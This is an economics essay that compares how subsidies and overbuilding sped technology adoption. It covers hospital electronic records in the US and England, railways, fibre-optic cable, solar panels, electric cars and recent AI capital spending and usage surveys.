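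Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not, which were mostly long-term care, psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points, as the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports. The annual rise therefore increased by 11 points among eligible hospitals and 3.2 points among ineligible ones, and the difference, about 8 points a year, is the estimated effect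 of the HITECH Act.

Over the five years from 2011, that comes to about 39 percentage points, roughly half of the total rise. Without the Act, about 45% of eligible hospitals would have had electronic records in 2015 instead of 84%, and at the pace the estimate implies, they would have taken another six years to reach that level.

Six years probably overstates the effect of the payments. The eligible hospitals were further along their S-curve in 2010, so their adoption would have sped up more than the ineligible hospitals' even without the money. But some ineligible hospitals may have adopted because nearby hospitals had, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

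Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, found a much smaller effect. They used the looser definition and studied only independent hospitals, 77% of which had adopted by 2011. They estimate that 67% would have done so without the Act, and that adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 anyway. By these estimates, the Act brought adoption forward by two years, at a cost of $48 million for each extra hospital that adopted. The cost is so high mainly because the government paid nearly eight hospitals for each one it persuaded, and the rest would have adopted without the money.

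The data behind the two-year estimate stop in the first year of payments, before the penalties and before most small and rural hospitals had adopted, so the estimate may be too low. It is reasonable to conclude from the two studies that the Act brought hospital adoption forward by between two and six years. China provides a rough check. Adoption in a sample of Chinese hospitals rose from 18.6% in 2007 to 85.3% in 2018, according to *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China*, although China's government was also promoting electronic records.

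### Cost, quality and doctors' time

*Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reviews research that found hospitals that reached meaningful use did not spend less per patient or earn higher margins than others. The evidence that electronic records make care safer is stronger, but most of it compares hospitals with full systems to hospitals with almost nothing. *Do Electronic Medical Records Improve Diabetes Quality in Physician Practices?* (2013) compared changes in diabetes care at 557 Minnesota clinics that adopted electronic records at different times, and advised policy makers not to expect large improvements in the short term.

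Averages hide large differences between hospitals. Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, studied operating costs at thousands of American hospitals between 1996 and 2009. Costs rose at first after hospitals adopted electronic records. In favourable places, such as cities, they fell after about three years, but elsewhere they were still higher after six. *Leveraging EHRs to Improve Hospital Performance* (2014) found signs that well-managed hospitals gained more from electronic records, though not clearly in lower mortality. Both results fit the idea that the gains depend on complements, such as good management, which the payments did not cover.

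Electronic records also take up doctors' time. In 2016 Christine Sinsky and colleagues reported that the 57 American doctors they observed spent nearly two hours on the record system and other desk work for every hour with patients. The study had no similar group of doctors using paper, so we can't tell how much of that time the computers added.

Sharing records between hospitals was one of the main arguments for the subsidy, because a hospital gains little from being able to send files that its neighbours can't read. This is a coordination failure that the government was well placed to fix. But in the first stage of meaningful use, a hospital only had to run one test of sending data to another provider. Hospitals and software companies also had reasons to make sharing difficult, because sharing makes it easier for customers to leave. Congress banned deliberate obstruction in 2016, after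 most hospitals had bought their systems. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* describes how critics came to see meaningful use as a box-ticking exercise that set targets for process but not for results.

### England's National Programme for IT

England's National Health Service (NHS) is tax-funded, and public bodies called trusts run its hospitals. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, which was to give every patient a detailed record that hospitals, community services and family doctors could all open. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the Department of Health signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion, with four companies in 2003 and 2004. Accenture took two regions, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) took one covering the North West and West Midlands, BT took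 London and Fujitsu took the South. The companies were to install systems almost everywhere by the end of 2007 and finish adding functions by 2010.

The parts of the programme that required little of hospital staff mostly worked. A broadband network reached every NHS site, and a system for storing and sharing scans reached every hospital that needed it. The department reported that the share of X-rays with a written report within 48 hours rose from 40% to 75%. An electronic booking service was available in 97% of acute trusts (which run general hospitals), but doctors used it for only about 52% of first outpatient referrals, compared with an expected 90%.

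The detailed records went badly. By March 2011, 19 of the 171 acute trusts in the original contracts had received a system. CSC's main product, Lorenzo, was still in development, and hospitals wanted far more tailoring than the contracts had allowed for. Accenture handed its regions to CSC in 2007 after setting aside $450 million for expected losses. The department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 in a dispute over changes hospitals had asked for. Fujitsu regarded the changes as new work that deserved more money, while the department thought most were needed to make the product usable.

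The department responded by cutting its order, but saved little. In London it halved the number of acute trusts covered by the contract and dropped all 1,243 family doctors' practices, yet the price fell by only £73 million, from £1,021 million. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records so far had not been value for money. The department replied that more than half of trusts had received some system, and that it paid suppliers only after trusts confirmed that the systems were working.

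That payment rule protected taxpayers less than it seems. The department had promised CSC at least 160 trusts as customers and couldn't deliver them, partly because many hospitals had become self-governing and could refuse. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013), CSC's contracts had covered 220 trusts for £3.1 billion, and the department now expected to pay about £2.2 billion, with only 22 trusts taking Lorenzo. The committee's earlier *IT in the NHS report* (2009) had warned that suppliers could be owed money even where trusts turned the system down.

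The UK government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the National Programme for IT in the NHS and manage its parts separately. A month earlier, Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, had said that a one-size-fits-all system was "proven to be unworkable" (Public Accounts Committee, *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS*, 2011).

The programme stayed within budget but delivered too little for the money. The department's estimate of the total cost fell from £12.7 billion in 2008 to £9.8 billion in 2013, although the later figure excludes Lorenzo's future costs and the cost of the Fujitsu dispute. The department estimated the benefits up to March 2012 at £3.7 billion, about half of what it had spent by then. It expected 98% of the benefits from the records in London and the South to come later.

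### Why one programme spread records faster

| | United States, HITECH Act | England, National Programme for IT |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the system | Each hospital, from certified products | The Department of Health and its regional contractors |
| What triggered payment | The hospital reported that it met targets for use | A trust confirmed that the supplier's system worked |
| Cost of not adopting | Lower Medicare rates from 2015 | None for the trust |
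| Who did the work of change | The hospital, with the incentive money to help | The trust, with no direct contract with the supplier |

American hospitals had the most to gain from completing adoption, and they could choose products that other hospitals already used. In England, suppliers had the incentive to install the systems, but trusts were responsible for training and for changing their own routines. Trusts had spent about £900 million on implementation by 2011. If a trust delayed, the supplier and the department bore most of the cost.

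The two health systems differ in other ways that would have affected the result. American hospitals bill for each treatment, and better documentation helps them charge more, so they had their own reasons to buy electronic records. The American market had several finished products in 2009, while England had contracted for one that didn't yet exist.

England's own experience supports the view that choice mattered. After 2011, trusts chose their own systems, later with £1.9 billion of government money, according to NHS England's *Digitising the frontline*. NHS England's *Data, Digital and Technology Transformation* (2025) reports that 90% of trusts had an electronic record by December 2023. That was still about a decade after American hospitals had come close to the same level, and trusts had better products to choose from by then.

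Both governments paid for adoption rather than better care because adoption was easier to check, and the United States, at least, achieved it. Paying for results would have been difficult, since sicker patients make a hospital's results look worse and gains can take years to appear. Neither government put much money into reorganising work.

### Have the benefits arrived yet?

A defender of the spending could argue that records had to be in place before anyone could use them well, and that the early disappointment is just the dip in the productivity J-curve. Adler-Milstein made a version of this argument in Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), saying that the American money might not feel well spent yet but would in a decade.

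Recent English figures give this some support. NHS England reported in 2025 that highly digitised trusts had 13% lower costs per admitted patient, 4.5% shorter stays and 17.5% fewer deaths from sepsis. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* reports that the quarter of large acute trusts with the highest digital scores do 8% more work per pound spent than the lowest quarter.

As with the electrified factories, these comparisons can't show that electronic records caused the difference, because well-run trusts are likely to be both more digital and more productive. The digital scores also come from a survey in which 205 trusts assessed themselves (Digital Health, *Only 30% of trusts with EPRs have integrated data flows, finds DMA*, 2026).

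Other evidence suggests that the reorganisation has stalled in places. In the 2025 survey, 93% of trusts had an electronic record, but only 30% had systems that fully exchanged data in both directions. The BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis* reports that 39 of 184 trusts kept their clinical notes entirely without paper in 2026, hardly more than in 2023. Nearly a third of the trusts that named their software used two or more record systems. Salford Royal hospital began moving its notes onto computers in 2000 and hasn't finished.

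Some of the missing work, such as regular staff training, is cheap. In a 2024 survey of English hospital staff, 44% said they had received no further training on the record system after joining their organisation. NHS England estimates that regular training saves 50 to 60 minutes of clinical time a week. If that is roughly right, trusts that already had the software have missed a large gain for years.

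American hospitals have progressed further in exchanging records, but slowly. In 2023, 14 years after the Act, a federal survey found that 70% could send, receive, find and integrate outside records at least sometimes, and 43% did so routinely. Hospitals in poorer areas were behind on exchange that year, according to *Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals*.

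New software may increase the value of earlier investment in electronic records. In a 2025 trial at Oxford University Hospitals, nearly 87% of users of an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes spent less time on documentation, and more than half saved at least 30 minutes a day. Such a tool is far more useful in a hospital that already has digital records to put the notes in.

Even if the benefits arrived late, the subsidy would not account for all of them. If the Act brought records forward by two years, it can have brought the benefits forward by about two years at most. The gain would be smaller if hospitals then waited for better software or rules on sharing that would have come at the same time without the Act. Late benefits are therefore a good argument for electronic records but a weaker one for paying to speed up their adoption.

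England's government is still pursuing the 2002 aim. Its Health Bill would create a single record for every patient (PoliticsHome, *The single patient record must have trust built into it*, 2026). The National Audit Office plans to report in winter 2026–27 on whether the NHS is on track to get the improvements it expects from integrating patient records (*Integrating patient records*).

### Software vouchers for small firms

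Help to Grow: Digital was a much smaller British programme that relied more on price alone. From January 2022, small and medium-sized firms could get a voucher for half the cost of approved software, up to £5,000. The government budgeted £296 million and aimed to help 100,000 firms over about three years.

Help to Grow: Digital received 1,507 applications and issued 1,377 vouchers, of which firms redeemed 830, according to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023). The scheme closed to new applicants in February 2023, two years early. Its final cost was £19.8 million, or almost £24,000 for each redeemed voucher, based on the total that the minister Kevin Hollinrake gave Parliament in a correction to an earlier figure (Hollinrake (2024), in *Help to Grow Digital Correction PQ191588*). The vouchers can't have cost more than £4.2 million, so most of the money went on setting up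 and running the scheme.

Many firms had never heard of the scheme. Others found nothing suitable, because at first it covered only two kinds of software. Officials had kept the list short partly to prevent fraud, after losses on pandemic support. Firms that applied often already knew what they wanted, although the scheme was meant for those that didn't. In a follow-up survey, 75% of respondents said they wouldn't have bought the software without the voucher, but only 106 firms answered, and subsidy recipients have some reason to say the subsidy was needed.

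American hospitals had known about electronic records for years, and the penalties made it expensive to ignore them. A voucher can't do much for an owner who doesn't know about the software or has no time to install it. Still, the government could end the voucher scheme after spending 7% of the budget, because it had mostly promised to pay only when firms came forward. When England's health department abandoned its national record system, it still owed its suppliers up to £2.9 billion under contracts signed before anyone knew how many hospitals would take it.

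## Building ahead of demand: railways, fibre-optic cable and solar panels

Building ahead of demand means laying track or cable, or building factories, before enough customers will pay prices that cover the cost. Private investors have often done this, betting that customers would come, as England's health department did with patient records. The surplus is called overcapacity, and its owners usually lose money on it.

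Building ahead of demand could still bring adoption forward in two ways. First, owners of idle capacity would rather sell it cheaply than earn nothing, and if they go bankrupt, the next owner pays less for it than it cost to build and can charge less. Second, manufacturers can learn to produce at lower cost as they make more.

### Britain's railway mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. In 1844 good harvests and high railway dividends set off a rush of new companies. Each line needed Parliament's approval, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, although some were never built.

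Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. The table uses figures from Odlyzko's (2010) *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

| Year | Miles open | Railway investment, share of GDP | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,148 | 1.0% | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 2.4% | £2,499 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 7.3% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 5.7% | £1,833 |
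| 1850 | 6,621 | 2.5% | £1,918 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 1.6% | £2,476 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 1.4% | £2,530 |

The new lines were used, but revenue per mile fell by 27% in three years and did not recover until 1856. In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, Campbell and Turner (2015), who put peak investment slightly lower, at 6.7% of GDP, attribute the fall to companies building many lines through thinly populated districts and others that duplicated existing routes. The share of links between neighbouring stations for which passengers had no alternative fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850.

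Competition helped passengers. Their numbers rose by 180% and the money they paid by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. (Part of that drop came from an 1844 law that made companies run at least one cheap train a day.)

Railway investors did badly. Promoters had told them that a mile of line would cost about £20,000, but the true cost was 50 to 100% higher, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Share prices fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Dividends dropped from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% in 1850. Campbell and Turner doubt that managers were simply foolish. If a company had refused to expand, rivals would have built into its territory, so each company had a reason to build even though all would have been better off if none had.

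The French government settled on a national railway plan in 1842, then lost years to quarrels over which cities to connect. In 1850 Britain had 476 km of line per million people and France had 80, according to *European Railways 1825-2001, an Overview* (Fremdling, 2002). The average person travelled about 83 km by train that year in Britain and 22 km in France, but French lines carried about 50% more passenger traffic per kilometre.

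Judging by the railway lengths in the Modern History Sourcebook's *Spread of Railways in 19th Century*, France reached Britain's 1850 railway density in the early 1870s, about 22 years later. But Britain had passed France's 1850 density in about 1839, so France was already about 11 years behind before the railway mania began. The mania therefore added at most about 11 years to Britain's lead.

The mania probably added less, because building slumped afterwards. Parliament approved 8 miles of new line in 1850. If the network had grown by the same number of miles each year from 1845 to 1860 and ended at the same length, it would have reached its 1850 size in late 1853, about three years later than it did. This assumes that Britain would have built as much by 1860 without the mania, which favours the sceptics.

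The haste left Britain with a badly arranged network. The historian Mark Casson estimated that about 13,000 miles of well-planned line could have done the work of the 20,000 that Britain had by 1914 (discussed in Odlyzko, 2016, *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*). A board of officials had tried to ration the schemes in 1844 and 1845, but Parliament overruled more than a third of its recommendations and the government then abolished it. Better planning would have saved a lot of track, but France's experience suggests that it might also have delayed Britain's network by several years.

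*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that a British railway mania in the 1830s made money for investors, though it was just as wild as the 1840s mania and about half as large. Companies were then linking the largest cities for the first time. That success helped persuade investors in the 1840s to ignore the warnings. After their losses, almost nobody would buy ordinary railway shares, according to *Railway mania of the 1860s*, but companies found other ways to raise money and a third boom followed.

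### The American telecoms boom

In 1996 the United States opened its telephone markets to new competitors, just as the web was taking off. A boom in telecoms investment began in 1997 and a bust followed in 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast.

Odlyzko estimates that companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks. That total, spread over several years, equalled about 1% of one year's GDP. Capital spending by the whole telecoms industry peaked at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000, so even by this wider measure the boom was far smaller than the railway mania.

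Carriers planned for internet traffic to double every 100 days. Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, found that it was growing by 75 to 150% a year, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. Over four years, traffic grows about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days and 16-fold if it doubles every year.

Like the railway companies, rival fibre-optic companies built their networks side by side. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes companies digging up the same streets in Washington month after month until the mayor suspended the work.

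The best-known figure for the glut is that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use by 2002. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a network engineers' forum discussion, gives this figure and says the surplus took at least ten years to use up. A forum discussion is weak evidence, but the two claims are compatible. If traffic had doubled every year and each fibre's capacity had stayed the same, all the fibre would have been in use in a little over five years. New lasers kept raising that capacity, so the surplus would have lasted longer.

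Telecoms companies worldwide ran up more than $1 trillion of debt, their shares lost $4 trillion in value and capital investment fell by half, according to Noam (2006). Caslon Analytics cites an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. A buyer who pays 13 cents on the dollar for a cable can profit at prices that would have bankrupted its builder.

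There is little sign that internet use rose to match the new fibre capacity. American traffic growth slowed to about 50 or 60% a year by the late 2000s, even though long-distance capacity was cheap. At the end of 2004 the United States had about 13 broadband subscriptions per 100 people and South Korea about 25. The American boom had laid cable between cities, but most homes still needed a faster connection on their own street. South Korea had concentrated on connecting homes, which its many apartment blocks made cheaper.

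Cheap undersea capacity probably helped Indian software companies and call centres win American customers, and cheap bandwidth made it easier to start video sites such as YouTube in 2005. It is unclear how long these businesses would otherwise have had to wait. But Communications of the ACM reports that much of the cable from the 1990s never connected to anything, and that companies have since been laying new fibre despite the unused miles.

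### Wright's law

The second way to bring adoption forward works through cost. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the general rule, now called Wright's law. Leaving out random shocks, it is:

c = c0 · (z / z0)^(−α)

Here z is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the next one, and c0 and z0 are the starting values. The learning rate is the fraction by which the unit cost falls each time z doubles. It equals 1 − 2^(−α), so a learning rate of 20% means α is about 0.32. At that rate, the unit cost falls to 0.8 of its starting level after one doubling, 0.64 after two, and 0.51 after three.

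Subsidising a product that isn't yet worth buying can make sense if producing more of it lowers its cost. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 panels, the next one costs $100, and buyers can get the same electricity elsewhere for the equivalent of $51.20. If the cost falls 20% each time total output doubles (a 20% learning rate), panels become competitive once output reaches 8,000. A subsidy that covers the gap until then costs about $98,000. With a 10% learning rate, output has to reach about 82,000, and the subsidy costs about $684,000. Halving the learning rate makes the programme about seven times as expensive, and planners have to guess the rate in advance.

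People who argue for building ahead of demand to cut costs also have to assume that output causes the fall in cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning that firms gain experience by producing and use it to improve the product. But cost might instead fall with time, as research and other industries advance. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by about α × r a year, where α is the law's exponent, and this looks the same as a simple time trend. Output grew fairly steadily for most of the technologies on which economists have tested the law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that forecasts based on output had very similar errors to those based only on past costs.

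Under Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows, a subsidy that doubles the pace of production would halve the wait for a given cost reduction, but it would have no effect if costs fell only with time. Causation can also run from falling costs to higher production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

### Solar panels from Japan to China

Solar panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and about $0.25 by the mid-2020s, in 2024 dollars, according to *Ray of Hope*, a slide presentation by Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026). The price fell roughly 20-fold before the mid-2000s, while governments paid for research and panels were still a niche product used in satellites, remote equipment and pocket calculators.

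Japan was the first country to subsidise solar panels for large numbers of buyers. From 1994 it paid households up to half the cost of a rooftop system, then reduced the subsidy year by year and ended it in 2005. The price of a system fell by about two thirds over that period. By 2005, Japanese companies were making nearly half of the world's solar cells.

From 2000, German law instead guaranteed anyone with a solar panel a fixed price for its electricity for 20 years. The price was at first about 50 euro cents per kWh, several times the market price. By 2010 Germany had more than 40% of the world's solar capacity. The payments promised to owners of panels installed by 2011 exceeded the market value of the electricity by roughly €100 billion, which customers paid through their electricity bills.

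German demand created an opening for Chinese factories. China's solar industry began by exporting and relied on local governments, which invested in factories and later arranged cheap loans from state banks (Nahm 2023). When European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, Beijing created a home market to save the manufacturers (IGCC, *How solar developed from the bottom up in China*). The world installed about 0.3 gigawatts (GW) of panels in 2000, 17 GW in 2010 and around 600 GW in 2024. China alone installed more than 300 GW in 2025.

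By then the industry had far more factories than it needed, with capacity to make over 1,000 GW of panels a year. Chinese companies were selling panels at a loss for around $0.10 a watt, and customers elsewhere took advantage. Pakistan imported about 17 GW in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of all its power plants, mostly for homes and businesses that wanted to avoid expensive grid electricity.

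Chinese demand still responded strongly to government support. The government ended guaranteed prices for new projects in June 2025. Developers rushed to install about 93 GW in May, then installed only 14 GW in June, much as the theory of expiring subsidies would predict.

### How much of the price fall did subsidies cause?

Chinese cities make a good test because they introduced solar subsidies at different times and most never did. In *Ray of Hope*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) read every Chinese solar regulation they could find and identified 43 cities, out of 358, that had offered subsidies by 2020. They compared each one with a weighted average of other cities that had followed similar trends before the subsidies began. Subsidies raised a city's solar patents by 64%, and output, exports and the number of firms also rose and stayed higher. Production and research subsidies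 helped the industry much more than installation subsidies, probably because subsidised installations can use panels made anywhere. Policies that offered encouragement but no money had no effect.

A city could gain by taking business from other cities, so the researchers also built a model of the whole country. In the model, local subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices from 2004 to 2020. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens benefits worth $1.65, before counting any reduction in emissions.

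Global solar panel prices fell 91% between 2004 and 2019, from roughly $5 a watt to $0.45. If Chinese subsidies caused half of that drop in dollar terms, panels would have cost about $2.70 a watt in 2019 without them. If they caused half of it in proportional terms, panels would have cost about $1.50. Actual prices fell to those levels in about 2010 and 2012 respectively, so under these assumptions the subsidies brought cheap solar power forward by seven to nine years.

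That is one of the largest effects of concentrated investment on any adoption timeline, but the estimate depends on the model. Only 19 cities subsidised production, and none subsidised research without also subsidising production. The finding that research subsidies were the best value therefore comes partly from the model's assumptions.

Research and other industries also helped lower the cost of solar panels. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied why panel costs fell from 1980 to 2012 and found that public and private research contributed most. Larger factories contributed nearly as much after 2001, and learning on the production line contributed less. They also argued that subsidies for buyers had encouraged companies to pay for much of that research and those factories, so research and subsidies were partly connected causes.

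Prices can also fall faster than production costs. The fall in solar prices between 2004 and 2019, when the world's installed capacity grew 173-fold (7.4 doublings), implies a learning rate of about 28%. The usual long-run estimate is nearer 20%. Silicon was scarce in the mid-2000s and manufacturers could charge more, so some of the later fall probably came from lower profits.

Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) found in preliminary work that competition from subsidised Chinese manufacturers reduced solar innovation in the rest of the world. Panels might have improved in other ways if American, German and Japanese companies had survived. In a later summary, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues accept that the effect on the rest of the world is an open question. They also warn that their result may not apply to mature industries such as shipbuilding, where there is less left to learn.

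### Electric cars in Norway and China

Norway is a test of what sustained support for buyers can do. It exempted electric cars from its purchase tax in 1990 and from its 25% value-added tax in 2001. It also gave their drivers free parking, free toll roads and access to bus lanes. For two decades almost nobody bought one, because the few cars available were small and slow. Sales grew quickly only after Nissan and Tesla began selling better models there in the early 2010s. Electric cars made up about 3% of new cars in 2012, 54% in 2020 and 96% in 2025.

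Denmark had a similar exemption but began to phase it out in 2016. Electric car sales there fell from more than 4,000 in 2015 to about 700 in 2017. The government then restored some of the support, and electric cars passed half of new sales in 2024, four years after Norway. That gap is a reasonable estimate of how much Norway's steady support sped up adoption, compared with the changing support in a rich neighbour. It might have been wider if Danish buyers had not had cheaper and better cars to choose from by 2024.

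Norway's tax exemptions for electric cars cost the government about 40 billion kroner ($4 billion) in lost revenue in 2022, or about 0.7% of GDP. The exemptions were worth so much to buyers because Norway taxes petrol cars heavily. Wealthy households buying expensive models gained the most, and since 2023 the government has charged value-added tax on the part of the price above a threshold.

Norway buys fewer than 200,000 new cars a year, too few to lower the world price of batteries much, but China's support for electric cars was large enough to do so. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that support at about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023, counting tax breaks, rebates, research, charging points and government purchases. Support per car fell from about $13,900 in 2018 to $4,600 in 2023. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids rose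 from 5% of Chinese vehicle sales in 2020 to nearly half in 2025.

Electric car sales in China kept climbing after the national purchase rebate ended in 2022, as they should after a successful temporary subsidy. But buyers still paid no purchase tax until the end of 2025, and cities such as Shanghai rationed licence plates for petrol cars. The plate rules cost the government very little and must explain some of the growth that people credit to spending. China's car factories ran at about half their capacity in 2024, and the price war that followed made electric cars cheaper for buyers but hurt most of the companies that built them.

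### When building early doesn't help

Idle capacity is useful only if it lasts until demand arrives. If demand fills 20% of a network and grows by 30% a year, the network will be full in a little over six years. A network that wears out after five years would never be full, while one that lasts 40 years would be full for more than 30 of them.

Railway embankments and glass fibre can stay useful for decades. Telephone companies still use the type of single-mode fibre they first laid in the early 1980s, though link speeds have since grown about a million-fold, according to the Fiber Optic Association. The switches and lasers at either end became obsolete within years, so an owner who left fibre unused and bought the electronics later lost much less than one who installed everything at once. The processors in AI data centres age more like the electronics than the fibre.

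Experience also doesn't lower the cost of some technologies, especially large ones built on site. British railway companies nearly tripled their network between 1845 and 1850, but they spent about £37,600 for every mile they added, compared with an average of £36,300 for the miles they already had. Each line needed its own land, bridges and cuttings, and the companies had built the easiest routes first.

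Nuclear power plants did worse on cost. Many American reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s. Costs rose because regulators demanded changes during construction, high interest rates made delays expensive, and utilities kept ordering different designs. France built many reactors to a few standard designs and kept its costs lower, but they still rose.

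WIPO lists modular design among the reasons some clean technologies spread quickly. A factory makes millions of identical solar panels, so it can try an improvement and use it on the next batch. Installation still has to be done site by site. In the mid-2020s a home system in the United States cost about $3 a watt, and the panels made up only about a tenth of that. A similar system in Australia cost less than half as much, mainly because permits were simpler and installers spent less on finding customers.

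## AI: what the spending has bought so far

Generative AI attracted customers before its building boom, whereas railway and fibre-optic companies built first and then waited for customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 100 million people a week were using it a year later, when the largest American technology firms had yet to raise their capital spending. Any effect of spending since then should therefore show up in how widely and intensively people use AI and in the benefits they get from it.

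### The size of the investment

Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. For 2026 they mostly used the companies' own forecasts, and for 2027 they made their own estimates.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billions | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

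The 2026 forecast already looks low. In February the first four companies together expected to spend about $650 billion that year, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By late October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). With Oracle's $65 billion, the total is roughly $795 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure.

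At 2.4% of GDP, the AI boom is larger than the telecoms boom, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5% of GDP at its peak, and about a third of the size of Britain's railway mania. The shares are approximate, because the companies also build outside the United States and not everything they buy is for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending.

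The companies have also signed contracts that reach far beyond 2026. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion in leases that hadn't begun and other obligations. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, puts the commitments of all five firms at more than $3 trillion, some of them running for decades. The firms will owe much of this money even if customers don't come, just as England's health department still owed money for record systems that hospitals turned down.

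Over the year to September, the four largest spenders had $62 billion in cash left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Their equipment also ages quickly, as the electronics of the fibre-optic boom did. Alphabet says about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years.

### Spread: more users, at a steady pace

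Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. The table combines their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) with two that the FRED Blog describes.

| | Start of series (2024) | Second quarter of 2026 |
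|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The share in the first row rose by 9.9 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 7.2 points in the next three quarters. Both periods work out to about 10 points a year, although capital spending roughly doubled in 2026. In the 21 months before the survey began, the share grew by about 25 points a year.

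The spending may still have sped up adoption. Growth in percentage points normally slows as a technology runs out of eager new users, and without the investment it might have slowed more. Data centres also take years to build, and much of the 2026 spending has yet to add any computing capacity. There is also no comparison group, because the same few companies sell the same products almost everywhere.

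Other evidence supports the survey's general picture. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used web browsing records from home computers and found that households took up ChatGPT at about the pace the surveys suggest. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' answers with official figures on firms across 303 country-industry combinations and found a correlation of 0.86.

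Figures for firms are much harder to interpret. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but it had changed its method, so this figure can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Before that change, the share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in a year, according to Allen. Another survey in the same Federal Reserve note found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, as TechInformed reports. Much of the gap arises because 18% is a share of firms and 78% is a share of workers. If one company with 900 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each don't, 10% of firms have adopted it but 91% of workers are at a firm that has.

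Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In 2025 it was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones.

### AI, electricity, the PC and the internet at the same age

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, compared AI with earlier technologies in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). Electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities. Most American homes did not have a computer until about 20 years after the first mass-market PC went on sale in 1981. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two.

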